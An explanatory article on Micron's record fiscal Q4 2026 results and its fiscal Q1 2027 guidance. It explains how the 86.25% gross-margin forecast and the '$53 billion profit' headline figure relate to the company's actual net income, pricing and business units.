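# Micron's 86.25% gross margin forecast and record profit in the 2026 memory shortage

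## What gross margin means and how memory chips are priced

Micron Technology, a memory chip maker based in Boise, Idaho, reported a record adjusted gross margin of 87.0% for the quarter that ended on 3 September 2026. *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) shows that the widely repeated 86.25% is the company's forecast for the following quarter. The "over $53 billion" in profit is part of the same forecast and refers to gross profit, which is much more than a company keeps after all its costs and tax.

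Memory chips hold the data and programs that a processor works on, and every phone, car, PC and server contains them. Their makers have long alternated between shortages, when prices are high, and gluts, when they lose money. This pattern is known as the memory cycle. In 2026, demand from AI data centers far exceeded what the factories could produce. Prices rose steeply, and Micron's profits rose with them.

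### From revenue to net income

An income statement starts with revenue, the money a company earns from sales in a period, and subtracts costs in stages. Suppose a company sells $100 million of chips in a quarter, and making them cost $40 million in silicon wafers, chemicals, electricity, factory wages and wear on the machines. The remaining $60 million is gross profit. Gross margin is gross profit as a percentage of revenue, in this case 60%. Subtracting $20 million for research, selling and administration leaves operating income of $40 million. Subtracting another $2 million for interest and $8 million for tax leaves net income of $30 million, which is what people usually mean by "profit".

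The right-hand column below holds the GAAP figures that Micron (2026) published for its quarter to 28 May 2026.

| | Invented company ($ million) | Micron, quarter to 28 May 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 41,456 |
| Cost of goods sold | 40 | 6,400 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** | **35,056** |
| Research, selling, administration and other operating costs | 20 | 1,738 |
| **Operating income** | **40** | **33,318** |
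| Interest and other items, net | 2 | 97 |
| Income tax | 8 | 4,978 |
| **Net income** | **30** | **28,243** |

The invented company keeps half of its gross profit as net income. Micron kept about four-fifths, because research and administration cost it only 4% of revenue. Tax was by far its largest deduction from gross profit. Even so, mistaking Micron's gross profit for its net income that quarter would overstate net income by almost 25%. Micron adds to the confusion by using "gross margin" in its tables for both the dollar amount and the percentage.

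Micron, like many American companies, publishes most of these lines twice. GAAP figures follow US accounting rules (generally accepted accounting principles). Adjusted, or non-GAAP, figures leave out items such as stock-based pay, gains and losses from settlements and from repaying debt early, restructuring costs, asset write-downs, and the tax effects of all these. For the May quarter, the only difference in gross margin was $143 million of stock-based pay, which lowered the GAAP figure to 84.6% from the adjusted 84.9%. In the quarter to August 2025, a smaller difference of $115 million produced a gap of a full percentage point, 44.7% against 45.7%, because revenue was only $11.3 billion. The August figures come from Micron's *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth* (2025).

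Adjustments can also lower profit, as in fiscal 2024, when Micron excluded a $200 million gain from a patent agreement. Excluding stock-based pay as a special item is harder to justify because it recurs every quarter and dilutes existing shareholders, so GAAP, which counts it as an expense, is the stricter measure. At Micron's present size, the choice between GAAP and adjusted figures hardly affects gross margin. It matters more for net income, which was $614 million higher on an adjusted basis in the May quarter.

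### Guidance and the fiscal calendar

Guidance is a company's own forecast for a coming quarter, usually a midpoint with a range. Micron issues it with the previous quarter's results, some weeks into the quarter being forecast. In September 2025 the company guided to an adjusted gross margin of 51.5%, plus or minus one point, for the quarter to November. It then reported 56.8%, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). On the same December call it guided to about 68% for the next quarter, and it later reported 74.9%. Micron beat its guidance in a rising market both times, so these results are weak evidence that it will do so when prices fall. The forecasts exclude possible acquisitions, further restructuring and changes in the book value of assets, and Micron accepts no duty to update them.

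The $53 billion gross profit figure is calculated by multiplying forecast revenue of $61.5 billion by the forecast gross margin of 86.25%. 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026) gives the $61.5 billion as the midpoint of the revenue forecast.

Micron's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, defines the company's fiscal year as the 52 or 53 weeks ending on the Thursday closest to 31 August, so its quarters differ from calendar quarters. Fiscal 2026 began on 29 August 2025, and its quarters ended on 27 November 2025 and on 26 February, 28 May and 3 September 2026. It was a 53-week year, and the extra week made fiscal Q4 fourteen weeks long, about 8% longer than usual. An extra week adds to revenue and gross profit in dollars but has little effect on gross margin, which is a ratio. Despite its name, fiscal Q1 2027, the quarter of the forecast, falls wholly within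 calendar 2026, running for thirteen weeks from 4 September to 3 December.

### DRAM, NAND and HBM

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory. It is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. Its forms include DDR for servers and PCs, LPDDR for phones and other devices that must save power, and GDDR for graphics cards.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is also DRAM. The manufacturer stacks several chips and links them with vertical connections through the silicon, so data moves in and out much faster and with less energy. The stacks sit beside AI processors, which need to read enormous amounts of data quickly. HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM and needs more wafers and factory space for the same number of bits.

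NAND, or flash memory, keeps its contents without power and is used in solid-state drives and phones. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit. In the quarter to November 2025, DRAM (including HBM) brought in 79% of Micron's revenue and NAND 20%, so the company's margin moves mostly with the price of DRAM.

Three companies dominate DRAM: Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, and Micron, which 박 ranks as the world's third-largest memory maker. All three also make NAND, competing with Kioxia of Japan, Sandisk of the United States and Yangtze Memory Technologies of China. A second Chinese company, ChangXin Memory Technologies, makes DRAM.

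### Contract and spot prices

Manufacturers build most memory to common industry standards. A DDR5 module from Samsung does much the same job in a server as one from Micron, and a customer who has tested both can shift orders to the cheaper one, so no maker can charge far more than its rivals for long. Memory is closer to copper or wheat than to processors, whose buyers often depend on software written for one design. Its price depends on supply and demand across the industry more than on any one company. HBM is less of a commodity, because customers design their processors around it and take a long time to approve a supplier.

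Large customers such as cloud companies and phone makers buy on contract, at prices they negotiate directly with the manufacturer, commonly for a month or a quarter at a time. Traders, distributors and makers of memory modules pay the spot price for smaller lots with immediate delivery. The spot price changes daily and often turns before contract prices do, so the industry watches it as an early sign. Contract prices matter far more for Micron's results because the company sells mainly through its own sales force and earns about half its revenue from ten customers.

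Micron wrote in 2025 that its long-term agreements typically leave price and quantity open to renegotiation as conditions change, and that customers are reluctant to commit to a fixed price for years in such a volatile market. HBM was already an exception, because by December 2025 Micron had agreed both price and volume for all the HBM it would supply in calendar 2026. During 2026 it also signed multi-year supply contracts with committed volumes and limits on price, which it calls strategic customer agreements.

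Memory companies sell so many products that prices are usually summarized as an average selling price, which is revenue divided by bits shipped. Bits shipped measure sales volume across all products, so revenue growth can be split into growth in volume and growth in price. In the quarter to November 2025, for example, Micron reported that NAND bit shipments had risen by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage and NAND prices by a percentage in the mid-teens. If those increases were 7% and 15%, revenue would have grown by about 23% (1.07 × 1.15 ≈ 1.23), close to the actual 22%. The average price can also rise without any single product becoming more expensive, if a company sells a larger share of its expensive products. Micron named a favorable mix as one cause of that quarter's increase.

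Memory prices swing widely even in more ordinary times. Over the five years to fiscal 2025, the yearly change in Micron's average DRAM price ranged from an increase in the low-40% range to a decrease in the high-40% range. NAND price changes ranged from an increase in the low-30% range to a decrease in the low-50% range. In some earlier periods, Micron sold memory for less than it cost to make.

### Why costs stay put when prices move

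The cost of a memory chip depends on how finely the factory can print circuits, how many layers and processing steps the design needs, and what share of the chips on each wafer work. These don't change with the market price, so a wafer made in a shortage uses roughly the same materials, machine time and labor as one made in a glut.

Much of the cost also hardly varies with output. Memory factories generally run around the clock, and their owners pay for the buildings and machines long before the first chip ships. Accountants spread that spending over later years as depreciation. Micron's depreciation and amortization in the nine months to May 2026 came to $6.9 billion, more than a third of its cost of goods sold, although some of it belongs to research and other activities. A company that cuts production saves little of this money and has fewer bits to spread it over, so its cost per bit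 rises. That gives makers a reason to keep producing when prices fall, which can prolong a glut.

Micron's revenue grew by $17.6 billion from the quarter ending in February 2026 to the quarter ending in May, while its cost of goods sold grew by $0.3 billion. About 98 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became gross profit.

A short formula captures the effect. Let *p* be the price per bit and *c* the cost per bit. A company that sells *q* bits has revenue of *pq* and costs of *cq*. Gross margin is (*pq* − *cq*)/*pq*, and since the volume cancels out,

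gross margin = 1 − *c*/*p*.

If a quantity of memory costs $5 to make and sells for $10, the gross margin is 1 − 5/10, or 50%. If the price doubles to $20 and the cost stays at $5, the margin rises to 1 − 5/20, or 75%. If the price doubles again to $40, the margin rises to 87.5%. Over these two doublings, gross profit on the same quantity rises from $5 to $15 to $35.

The margin therefore becomes less sensitive to price as it rises. A 1% price rise adds about half a percentage point to a margin of 50%, but only about 0.13 points to one of 87%. When the margin is already high, a small change in it can mean a large change in prices and in dollars earned. Rearranging the formula gives *p*/*c* = 1/(1 − margin), so the price is twice the cost at a margin of 50%, four times the cost at 75%, and about 7.7 times the cost at 87%. If the price of the $40 memory halves, the margin is still 75%, but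 two more halvings bring it to zero.

Real costs are not quite constant. Each new generation of chips generally fits more bits on a wafer, which lowers *c*, and halving the cost would raise the margin as much as doubling the price. Changes in cost also take time to reach the accounts. Micron held 126 days' worth of inventory at the end of November 2025, so much of the cost it reports in a quarter is for chips made months earlier. The company-wide margin is an average over products with different ratios of cost to price. In the quarter to May 2026, the gross margins of Micron's four business units ranged from 79% in automotive and embedded memory to 87% in both its core data center unit and its mobile and PC unit.

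## The forecast that produced the 86.25% and $53 billion figures

On 30 September 2026, Micron released its results for the quarter just ended and its forecast for the next one, fiscal Q1 2027. It expected revenue of $61.5 billion, plus or minus $1.5 billion, and adjusted earnings per share of $38.15, plus or minus $1.00. It forecast an adjusted gross margin of about 86.25% and, as 박 reported, a GAAP gross margin of about 85.95%.

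### From the guidance to the headline

Tom's Hardware, a news site about computer components, covered the announcement the next day. Morales (2026), in *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*, described the figures as a forecast, but the second half of the headline presented them as results: "record 86.25% gross margin drives over $53 billion in quarterly profit".

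Slashdot, where editors post short summaries of technology news for readers to discuss, quoted the article's main passage that afternoon in *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). In that passage, Morales presents both the $61.5 billion of revenue and the 86.25% margin as forecasts, "implying a gross profit of more than $53 billion", then covers operating expenses, tax and earnings per share. Slashdot's editor left the second half of the article's headline out of the post's title and wrote that Micron "is forecasting" the margin.

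Three words in the headline are misleading. "Record" is right for the revenue forecast but wrong for the margin, because Micron had just reported 87.0%. "Drives" is in the present tense, although the quarter had more than two months left. "Profit" without "gross" will make most readers think of net income. The first half of the headline is correct, which adds to the confusion. Micron did generate a record profit in the quarter it had just reported, with GAAP net income of $37.7 billion. A reader who combines the two halves will take $53 billion to be that record profit and overstate it by about 41%.

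The $53 billion figure is also less certain than it looks. Multiplying the revenue and margin forecasts gives $53.04 billion, so a revenue shortfall of 0.1% would bring gross profit below $53 billion. At the same margin, the two ends of the revenue range give gross profits of $51.8 billion and $54.3 billion. At the GAAP margin of 85.95%, the midpoint gives $52.9 billion, so "over $53 billion" is true only of the adjusted figure. The 0.3-percentage-point gap between the two margins amounts to about $185 million. It is probably stock-based pay for manufacturing staff, which was the only difference between the two margins in Micron's June guidance, at $159 million.

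### From gross profit to net income

The same Slashdot passage lists operating expenses of about $2.06 billion, a tax rate of about 15.5% and about 1.15 billion shares, which are needed to calculate Micron's expected net profit and earnings per share from its gross profit. All amounts below are on an adjusted basis.

| Fiscal Q1 2027, at the midpoint of guidance | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 61.50 |
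| Cost of goods sold (13.75% of revenue) | 8.46 |
| **Gross profit** | **53.04** |
| Operating expenses | 2.06 |
| **Operating income** | **50.98** |
| Tax at 15.5% | 7.90 |
| **Net income by subtraction** | **43.08** |
| **Net income from earnings per share ($38.15 × 1.15 billion)** | **43.87** |

Micron's own forecast of its net profit is therefore about $43.9 billion. That would still be a record, but it is $9.2 billion less than the figure in the headline, mostly because of tax.

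The two ways of calculating net income differ by about $0.8 billion, most likely because the subtraction leaves out the interest Micron earns on its cash. In the quarter to May 2026, Micron earned $215 million of interest, a return of roughly 0.9%, as its cash and investments grew from about $17 billion to $30 billion. By 3 September they had reached $73.5 billion, according to 财联社. At the same rate of return, that amount would earn almost $0.7 billion in a quarter, or a little under $0.6 billion after tax. Rounding could account for the rest, since net income would be $0.2 billion lower if the true number of shares were 1.145 billion instead of 1.15 billion. This explanation is an inference from the published figures and does not come from Micron.

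Operating expenses would be $2.06 billion, down from $2.57 billion in fiscal Q4 2026. Nearly all of the drop is because the fiscal Q4 figure included $0.5 billion for a patent license. Without it, the two quarters are almost level.

The earnings range of plus or minus $1.00 a share mostly reflects the range for revenue. If revenue were $1.5 billion above the midpoint at the same margin, gross profit would be $1.3 billion higher and net income $1.1 billion higher, or about $0.95 a share. Micron forecasts a gross margin of "approximately" 86.25% and gives no range. A year earlier, it gave a range of plus or minus one percentage point.

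### Why the forecast margin is lower than the last one

The 86.25% forecast is below the 86.7% analysts had expected. It would be Micron's second-highest gross margin, 0.75 percentage points below the 87.0% of fiscal Q4 2026. The Tom's Hardware headline called the figure a record, but 杨's headline, *美光Q4营收增近四倍、Q1指引超预期，但毛利率指引逊色，盘后先涨后跌*, called it the weak part of the guidance.

The margin shortfall of 0.45 points on revenue of $61.5 billion amounts to less than $0.3 billion of gross profit. Analysts had expected revenue of only $57.0 billion, according to figures from the data company LSEG cited by 박, or $56.8 billion, according to 财联社. At the margin analysts expected, the LSEG figure gives a gross profit of $49.4 billion, $3.6 billion less than Micron's forecast. Micron's forecast for earnings per share was also 6% or 8% higher than analysts expected, depending on which average is used.

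Even so, the share price rose only about 2% in after-hours trading and then slipped back, 财联社 reported, whereas the previous results had lifted it by more than 13%. 杨 cites Morgan Stanley's view that investors had gone from asking how good conditions could get to asking how long they would last. The first fall in the margin after a year of steep rises matters more to such investors than its size in dollars would suggest.

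Micron's chief financial officer, Mark Murphy, told analysts that gross margin would be at its lowest for fiscal 2027 in the first quarter. According to 杨, Murphy expects the margin to rise in the remaining quarters while price increases moderate. 钛媒体's *美光科技CFO：2027财年第一财季收入将达615亿美元，各季度毛利率预计逐步回升* also reports that he forecast a low point followed by a gradual recovery. Murphy doesn't explain the dip in either report.

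Slower price increases alone can't explain the fall in margin from 87.0% to 86.25%, because any increase in the price per bit raises the margin if the cost per bit stays the same. For the margin to fall that much, the ratio of price to cost has to drop by more than 5%, from about 7.7 to 7.3. If prices are still rising, either the average bit must cost more to make or Micron must be selling a larger share of lower-margin products.

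Costs appear to be rising. The guidance implies a cost of goods sold of about $8.5 billion, up 20% from $7.0 billion in fiscal Q4, even though the quarter is a week shorter. Higher volume probably explains only part of the increase, because Micron expects DRAM and NAND shipments to grow by 20-odd percent over a whole year.

HBM could explain much of the remainder, because it needs more wafers than conventional DRAM and Micron expects its HBM shipments to grow faster. HBM also seems to be less profitable at present, since 박 reports that Micron expects a sharp rise in HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the profitability gap. The timing also makes HBM a plausible cause. The HBM prices that Micron had settled by December 2025, before most of the rise in ordinary DRAM prices, still apply in fiscal Q1 2027. The higher prices for 2027 would first show up in fiscal Q2, when Murphy expects the margin to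 start rising again. However, spending on new products or new production lines could have the same effect on costs, and the guidance doesn't separate these causes.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Micron's results exceeded its guidance in every quarter of fiscal 2026. The table shows the first and last quarters alongside the current forecast, with adjusted margins and earnings.

| | Fiscal Q1 2026 | Fiscal Q4 2026 | Fiscal Q1 2027 |
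|---|---|---|---|
| Date of guidance | 23 September 2025 | 24 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Revenue, guidance ($ billion) | 12.5 ± 0.3 | 50.0 ± 1.0 | 61.5 ± 1.5 |
| Revenue, result ($ billion) | 13.64 | 54.23 | not yet reported |
| Gross margin, guidance | 51.5% ± 1.0 | about 86% | about 86.25% |
| Gross margin, result | 56.8% | 87.0% | not yet reported |
| Earnings per share, guidance | $3.75 ± 0.15 | $31.00 ± 1.00 | $38.15 ± 1.00 |
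| Earnings per share, result | $4.78 | $33.42 | not yet reported |

Micron also beat its forecasts in the two quarters between. Its gross margin for fiscal Q2 2026 was about seven percentage points above the forecast, and on its June 2026 earnings call the company said fiscal Q3 revenue, gross margin and earnings per share all exceeded the high end of its guidance.

These were large errors for forecasts that Micron made almost four weeks into the quarter. Revenue in fiscal Q4 2026 was 8.5% above the midpoint and $3.2 billion above the top of the range. Cost of goods sold was about $7.0 billion, as the June guidance had implied, so nearly all of the unexpected $4.2 billion of revenue became gross profit. This suggests that prices rose, since selling more memory would have raised costs. Earnings per share exceeded the midpoint by a slightly smaller 7.8%, partly because of the patent license.

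Micron's revenue exceeded its forecast by similar proportions in fiscal Q1 2026 (9.1%) and fiscal Q4 2026 (8.5%), but its gross margin beat the forecast by more than five points in Q1 and by only one in Q4. Most of the difference arises because a high margin is less sensitive to price. If costs do not change, prices 9.1% higher than expected raise a margin of 51.5% to 55.6%, while prices 8.5% higher raise a margin of 86% to 87.1%.

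The forecast of 86.25% could be too low in the same way. If costs match the guidance, prices about 6% higher than Micron assumed would bring the margin back to 87.0%, on revenue of about $65 billion. That is $2 billion above the top of the guided range, but a smaller surprise than the 8.5% in fiscal Q4. Another 8.5% surprise would mean revenue of almost $67 billion and a record margin of about 87.3%. The forecast dip is therefore weak evidence that the margin has peaked. However, Micron may have allowed for more of the price increases this time, especially if they are becoming smaller and easier to predict, as Murphy expects.

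EconoTimes' *Micron Forecasts $61.5 Billion in Fiscal Q1 2027 Revenue* (2026) still gave the figures as a forecast on 1 November. The quarter ended on 3 December 2026, and as of 5 December Micron had not reported its results. Micron published the previous year's first-quarter results on 17 December 2025, 20 days after that quarter ended. The same interval would put the next report at about 23 December 2026.

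## What Micron earned in the quarter reported on 30 September 2026

Between 29 May and 3 September 2026, Micron had revenue of $54.23 billion and GAAP net income of $37.70 billion, or $32.87 a share, according to dpa-AFX's *Micron Technology Profit Climbs In Q4* (2026). Revenue in those fourteen weeks was 45% higher than in all of fiscal 2025, and net income was more than four times as high.

### From revenue to net income

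The table compares fiscal Q4 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. The operating and net income figures come from 박 and 财联社. StockStory's *MU Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) also reports the adjusted operating income. Amounts with one decimal place are calculated from the published margins.

| $ billion | Fiscal Q4 2025, GAAP | Fiscal Q4 2026, GAAP | Fiscal Q4 2026, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.32 | 54.23 | 54.23 |
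| Cost of goods sold | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| **Gross profit** | **5.1** | **47.1** | **47.2** |
| Gross margin | 44.7% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| Operating expenses | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| **Operating income** | **3.65** | **43.75** | **44.64** |
| Operating margin | 32.3% | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| Tax, interest and other items, net | 0.45 | 6.05 | 6.24 |
| **Net income** | **3.20** | **37.70** | **38.40** |

The GAAP gross margin rose by more than two percentage points from the May quarter, but the operating margin rose by only 0.3 points because operating expenses almost doubled, from $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion. The $0.5 billion patent license accounts for about a third of that increase. Micron also raised that year's performance bonuses for all employees, and it spent $1.91 billion on research and development, 83% more than a year earlier.

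Micron included the cost of the patent license in its adjusted figures, although in fiscal 2024 it had excluded the gain from a patent agreement. The treatment is inconsistent, but both choices lowered adjusted profit. Without the license cost, the adjusted operating margin would have been about 83.2%.

Micron's results moderately beat analysts' forecasts. Its revenue was 5% or 6% above the average forecast, which was $51.07 billion according to Wheatley (2026) in *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand*, $51.49 billion according to 财联社, and $50.95 billion according to StockStory. Its adjusted gross margin was 0.8 points above the average forecast of 86.2%.

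### Cash flow and the full year

Micron's operations generated $43.97 billion of cash in the quarter. The company spent $10.77 billion of it on factories and equipment, net of contributions such as government grants. That left $33.20 billion, which Micron reports as adjusted free cash flow.

Operating cash flow was $6.3 billion higher than net income and $10.1 billion higher than analysts had expected. Customer deposits probably explain much of both gaps, since Micron's long-term liabilities under customer contracts grew by $12.3 billion during the quarter. Cash flow therefore overstates what Micron earned from memory delivered that quarter, and net income is the better measure.

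Micron's debt fell from $14.6 billion to $5.2 billion over the year, and it ended the year with $73.5 billion of cash and investments. Murphy, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the company expects to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time, mainly by buying back shares. According to 鲍奕龙's *美光电话会* (2026), Micron intends to step up these payments from 9 December 2026, the second anniversary of its final agreement under the CHIPS Act, the US law that subsidizes chip factories.

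| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Share of fiscal 2026 earned in Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 37.38 | 133.19 | 41% |
| Operating income, GAAP ($ billion) | 9.77 | 99.34 | 44% |
| Net income, GAAP ($ billion) | 8.54 | 84.97 | 44% |
| Adjusted free cash flow ($ billion) | 3.72 | 62.31 | 53% |
| Gross margin, adjusted | 40.9% | 81.1% | – |
| Earnings per share, adjusted | $8.29 | $75.52 | – |

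Fiscal 2026 was a record year for Micron. Its annual gross margin was 81.1%, compared with a simple average of about 76% across the four quarters, because the later quarters had both higher revenue and higher margins. Operating cash flow for the year was $89.68 billion, and net capital spending was $27.37 billion, about twice the $13.8 billion of fiscal 2025.

### The extra week

News reports correctly gave revenue as up 379% from a year earlier and 31% from the previous quarter. The 379% increase made revenue 4.8 times as large, so it almost quintupled, rather than "almost" quadrupling as Wheatley's headline states.

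Both percentages also compare the fourteen-week fiscal Q4 with thirteen-week quarters, so weekly averages give a fairer comparison.

| | Over a year, as reported | Over a year, per week | Over a quarter, as reported | Over a quarter, per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +379% | +345% | +31% | +21% |
| Operating income, GAAP | +1,097% | +1,012% | +31% | +22% |
| Net income, GAAP | +1,078% | +994% | +33% | +24% |

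The extra week affects growth over the quarter more than growth over the year, which is very large with or without it. At Micron's average weekly revenue of $3.87 billion, one additional week accounts for about 30% of the $12.8 billion increase since the May quarter. This share is approximate because Micron's sales vary from week to week and prices were rising during the quarter.

Micron's forecast implies that weekly revenue will rise 22% in fiscal Q1 2027, slightly more than the 21% rise in fiscal Q4. Total revenue would grow more slowly, by 13% to $61.5 billion after 31% growth in fiscal Q4, because fiscal Q4 had fourteen weeks and fiscal Q1 has thirteen. Weekly cost of goods sold would rise faster than weekly revenue, by about 30%.

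Volume contributed little in fiscal Q4. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) gives the changes from the previous quarter:

| | Revenue ($ billion) | Change in revenue | Change in average selling price | Change in bit shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 39.8 | +27% | high-teens % | mid-single-digit % |
| NAND | 14.1 | +42% | about +30% | about +10% |

The quarter was 7.7% longer than the one before. If DRAM bit shipments rose by 6%, Micron shipped almost 2% less DRAM per week than in the spring. NAND shipments per week rose by only about 2%. Essentially all the growth in weekly revenue therefore came from higher average prices.

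NAND made up 26% of Micron's revenue, up from 20% a year earlier. Micron sold nearly $10 billion of solid-state drives for data centers, more than ten times as much as a year earlier. Those drives accounted for over two-thirds of its NAND revenue.

### The four business units

Micron divides its business mainly by customer. The cloud memory unit sells DRAM to the largest cloud companies and HBM to all data center customers. The core data center unit sells DRAM to server manufacturers and solid-state drives to all types of data centers. The mobile and client unit covers phones and PCs ("client" is the industry's term for PCs and other devices that people use directly). The automotive and embedded unit covers cars, industrial machines and similar equipment.

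The year-earlier gross margins below come from Statementdog's *美光科技 (MU) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of Micron's September 2025 earnings call. The operating margins come from 박 and from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

| Business unit | Revenue, fiscal Q4 2026 ($ billion) | Change from previous quarter | Gross margin, fiscal Q4 2025 | Gross margin, fiscal Q4 2026 | Operating margin, fiscal Q4 2026 |
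|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core data center | 18.0 | +56% | 41% | 90% | 85% |
| Cloud memory | 16.3 | +18% | 59% | 83% | 76% |
| Mobile and client | 13.1 | +14% | 36% | 90% | 88% |
| Automotive and embedded | 6.8 | +47% | 31% | 84% | 79% |

The two data center units brought in 63% of revenue and about 65% of its growth over the year. Core data center revenue grew from $1.6 billion to $18.0 billion, overtaking cloud memory as the largest unit. The unit had a gross margin of 90%, and solid-state drives account for more than half of its sales. Even if its DRAM had a margin of 95%, the drives would have needed about 86% to produce that average, so the margin on NAND was at most slightly below that on the best DRAM.

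A 90% margin means Micron sold memory for ten times what it cost to make, and an 83% margin means about six times. If cloud memory had also reached 90%, Micron's company-wide gross margin would have been about 89%.

### Why the unit that sells HBM had the lowest margin

A year earlier, cloud memory had by far the highest gross margin of the four units. HBM was then a premium product, and ordinary DRAM earned much less. The cloud unit's margin has since risen 24 points, but the other three units' margins have risen 49 to 54 points and passed it.

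The most likely reason is the timing of HBM contracts. By September 2025, Micron had agreed 2026 prices with most customers for HBM3E, the generation of HBM it was then selling. Its overall adjusted gross margin at the time was 45.7%. HBM buyers kept these early prices, while buyers of ordinary DRAM paid more each time they renegotiated.

Micron has confirmed part of this explanation. It expects higher HBM prices in 2027 to narrow the profitability gap, so HBM must have the lower margin now. Micron did not say that this is why the cloud unit came last, but the growth figures are consistent with it. Chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra told analysts that HBM revenue grew faster than total revenue in fiscal Q4. Total revenue rose 31% and the cloud unit's revenue rose only 18%, so HBM must have become a larger part of the unit's sales. This is also true if Mehrotra meant growth over the year, when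 total revenue rose 379% and the cloud unit's rose 258%.

Other causes may have contributed. The largest cloud companies buy enough memory to bargain for lower prices, and some may have contracts that cap what they pay. But bargaining power can't be the whole explanation, because the unit also served these companies a year earlier, when it had the highest margin. Micron was also increasing production of HBM4, the next generation, and new chips usually cost more to make until fewer of them are defective.

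Micron doesn't publish a margin for HBM, but suppose the rest of the cloud unit's sales had a 90% gross margin, like those of core data center. To bring the unit's average down to 83%, HBM's margin would have to be 76% if it made up half the unit's revenue, or 69% if it made up a third. Either margin would be extraordinary in a normal year, but in the summer of 2026 Micron would have earned more by selling ordinary DRAM.

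That gave Micron a strong argument in negotiations for 2027, because wafers used for HBM can't be used for ordinary DRAM. Evertiq reports that Micron has agreed terms for the vast majority of its HBM supply for calendar 2027, at significantly higher prices. Micron hasn't said how large the increase is. In the example, a 50% price rise with no change in cost would lift HBM's margin from 76% to 84%, or from 69% to 79%. Either would narrow the gap considerably but not close it, as Micron expects.

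### The 88% margin on "consumer" memory

Two days after the results, Tom's Hardware reported that Micron "now has an 88% margin on consumer memory". This is the operating margin of Micron's mobile and client unit, up from 29% a year earlier. It is comparable with the company's adjusted operating margin of 82.3%, not its gross margin of 87.0%. The unit's gross margin was 90%.

"Consumer" is also a loose description, because the unit sells mainly to manufacturers of phones and PCs. The 88% is Micron's margin on those sales and excludes anything the manufacturers or shops earn on the finished device.

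Mobile and client had the highest operating margin because its overheads were very low. Its operating margin was two points below its gross margin, which implies expenses of roughly $0.3 billion on $13.1 billion of sales. The gap for cloud memory was seven points, or about $1.1 billion, perhaps because HBM needs so much development work. Core data center earned about $16.2 billion of gross profit, compared with $11.8 billion for mobile and client, because it had the same rounded gross margin on much higher sales. Tom's Hardware nevertheless calls mobile and client the largest contributor to the record gross margin.

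The same article reports that the mobile and client unit was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter. The latest quarter was a week longer, so the unit's weekly shipments fell by at least 7%. Its revenue still rose 14%, so its average price per bit rose by more than 14%. If total shipments fell by 5%, for example, the average price rose by 20%.

The unit also became more profitable while selling less, with its gross margin rising from 87% in the May quarter to 90% in this one. Given its revenue, those margins imply that cost of goods sold fell from about $1.5 billion to $1.3 billion, while gross profit grew from about $10.0 billion to $11.8 billion.

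Weak sales of finished devices probably explain some of the lower shipments. Micron expects that the number of phones and the number of PCs sold in calendar 2026 may each fall by a double-digit percentage, but it still expects revenue in these markets to grow because demand is strong for expensive models, on which the company concentrates. Almost half of the unit's revenue came from chips made with 1-gamma, Micron's newest DRAM process in volume production. The newer process probably helped the margin by lowering the cost per bit, but most of the improvement came from a price increase of more than 14% in one quarter.

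### A small move in the share price

Wheatley attributes the muted after-hours reaction to the fact that most investors already expected excellent results. Micron's shares had gained more than 500% in twelve months and 273% since the start of 2026, more than those of any other company in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the United States.

Micron's adjusted earnings per share rose elevenfold, from $3.03 in fiscal Q4 2025 to $33.42 a year later, while its share price rose a little more than sixfold. Investors were therefore paying a little over half as much for each dollar of quarterly earnings as they had a year before. They had priced in a lot of growth, but they were valuing Micron as a company whose profits could fall again.

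## How price rises lifted the margin from 46% to 87% in a year

Micron's adjusted gross margin rose in every quarter of fiscal 2026. The fiscal Q2 2026 figures below come from Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era* (2026), the fiscal Q4 2026 figures from the press reports already cited, and the rest from Micron's other quarterly releases.

| | Fiscal Q4 2025 | Fiscal Q1 2026 | Fiscal Q2 2026 | Fiscal Q3 2026 | Fiscal Q4 2026 |
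|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 11.32 | 13.64 | 23.86 | 41.46 | 54.23 |
| **Gross margin, adjusted** | **45.7%** | **56.8%** | **74.9%** | **84.9%** | **87.0%** |
| Cost of goods sold, adjusted ($ billion) | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Gross profit, adjusted ($ billion) | 5.2 | 7.8 | 17.9 | 35.2 | 47.2 |
| Operating margin, adjusted | 35.0% | 47.0% | 69.0% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Net income, GAAP ($ billion) | 3.20 | 5.24 | 13.79 | 28.24 | 37.70 |

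Quarterly revenue rose by $42.9 billion over the year, while the cost of goods sold rose by only $0.9 billion, from about $6.1 billion to about $7.0 billion. Most of the cost increase came in the last quarter, when the extra week added about $0.5 billion. By May 2026, revenue had grown to 3.7 times its starting level and costs had risen by 2%.

Net income grew even faster, to almost twelve times its starting level, because operating expenses also grew much more slowly than revenue. On a GAAP basis, these expenses fell from 12% of revenue in fiscal Q4 2025 to 4% in fiscal Q3 2026, before the patent license and higher bonuses raised them to 6%. When many costs are fixed, profit grows by a larger percentage than revenue, an effect analysts call operating leverage. *Micron postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global by Ansari and Garg (2026), lists operating leverage as a feature of the fiscal Q3 results,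 along with exceptionally strong pricing and the rapid adoption of HBM.

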